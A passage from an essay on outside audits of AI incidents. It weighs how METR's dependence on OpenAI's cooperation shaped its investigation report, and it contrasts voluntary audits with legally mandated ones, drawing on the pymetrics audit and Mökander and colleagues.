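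METR admits to some of this pressure in a footnote. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions and argue that the investigation sets a strong precedent.

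Their reply is partly convincing. Without OpenAI's help they would have had no transcripts, and an independent auditor can't explain much without evidence. They also published the admission and the limits on their work, so readers can take both into account. The pymetrics auditors similarly published their contract.

Even with disclosure, though, readers can't tell which sentences would have been sharper, and the questions that the company kept out of scope remain unexamined. The pressure METR describes exists largely because companies can decline to invite anyone. If the law required an outside investigation after a serious incident, the next company couldn't refuse one for fear of a harsh report. METR would still want to be on good terms with OpenAI, but OpenAI would lose its strongest leverage.

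Mökander and colleagues, approaching the question from the regulator's side, similarly think that audits can't work without either strong legal compulsion or the cooperation of the system's owner. They want regulators to authorise independent agencies to carry out audits, while keeping the power to impose penalties. Voluntary audits would still be useful, since a company that invites researchers in can show them things that no regulator would have thought to demand. But a bank negotiating the terms would know that a regulator could send in an auditor if it refused.
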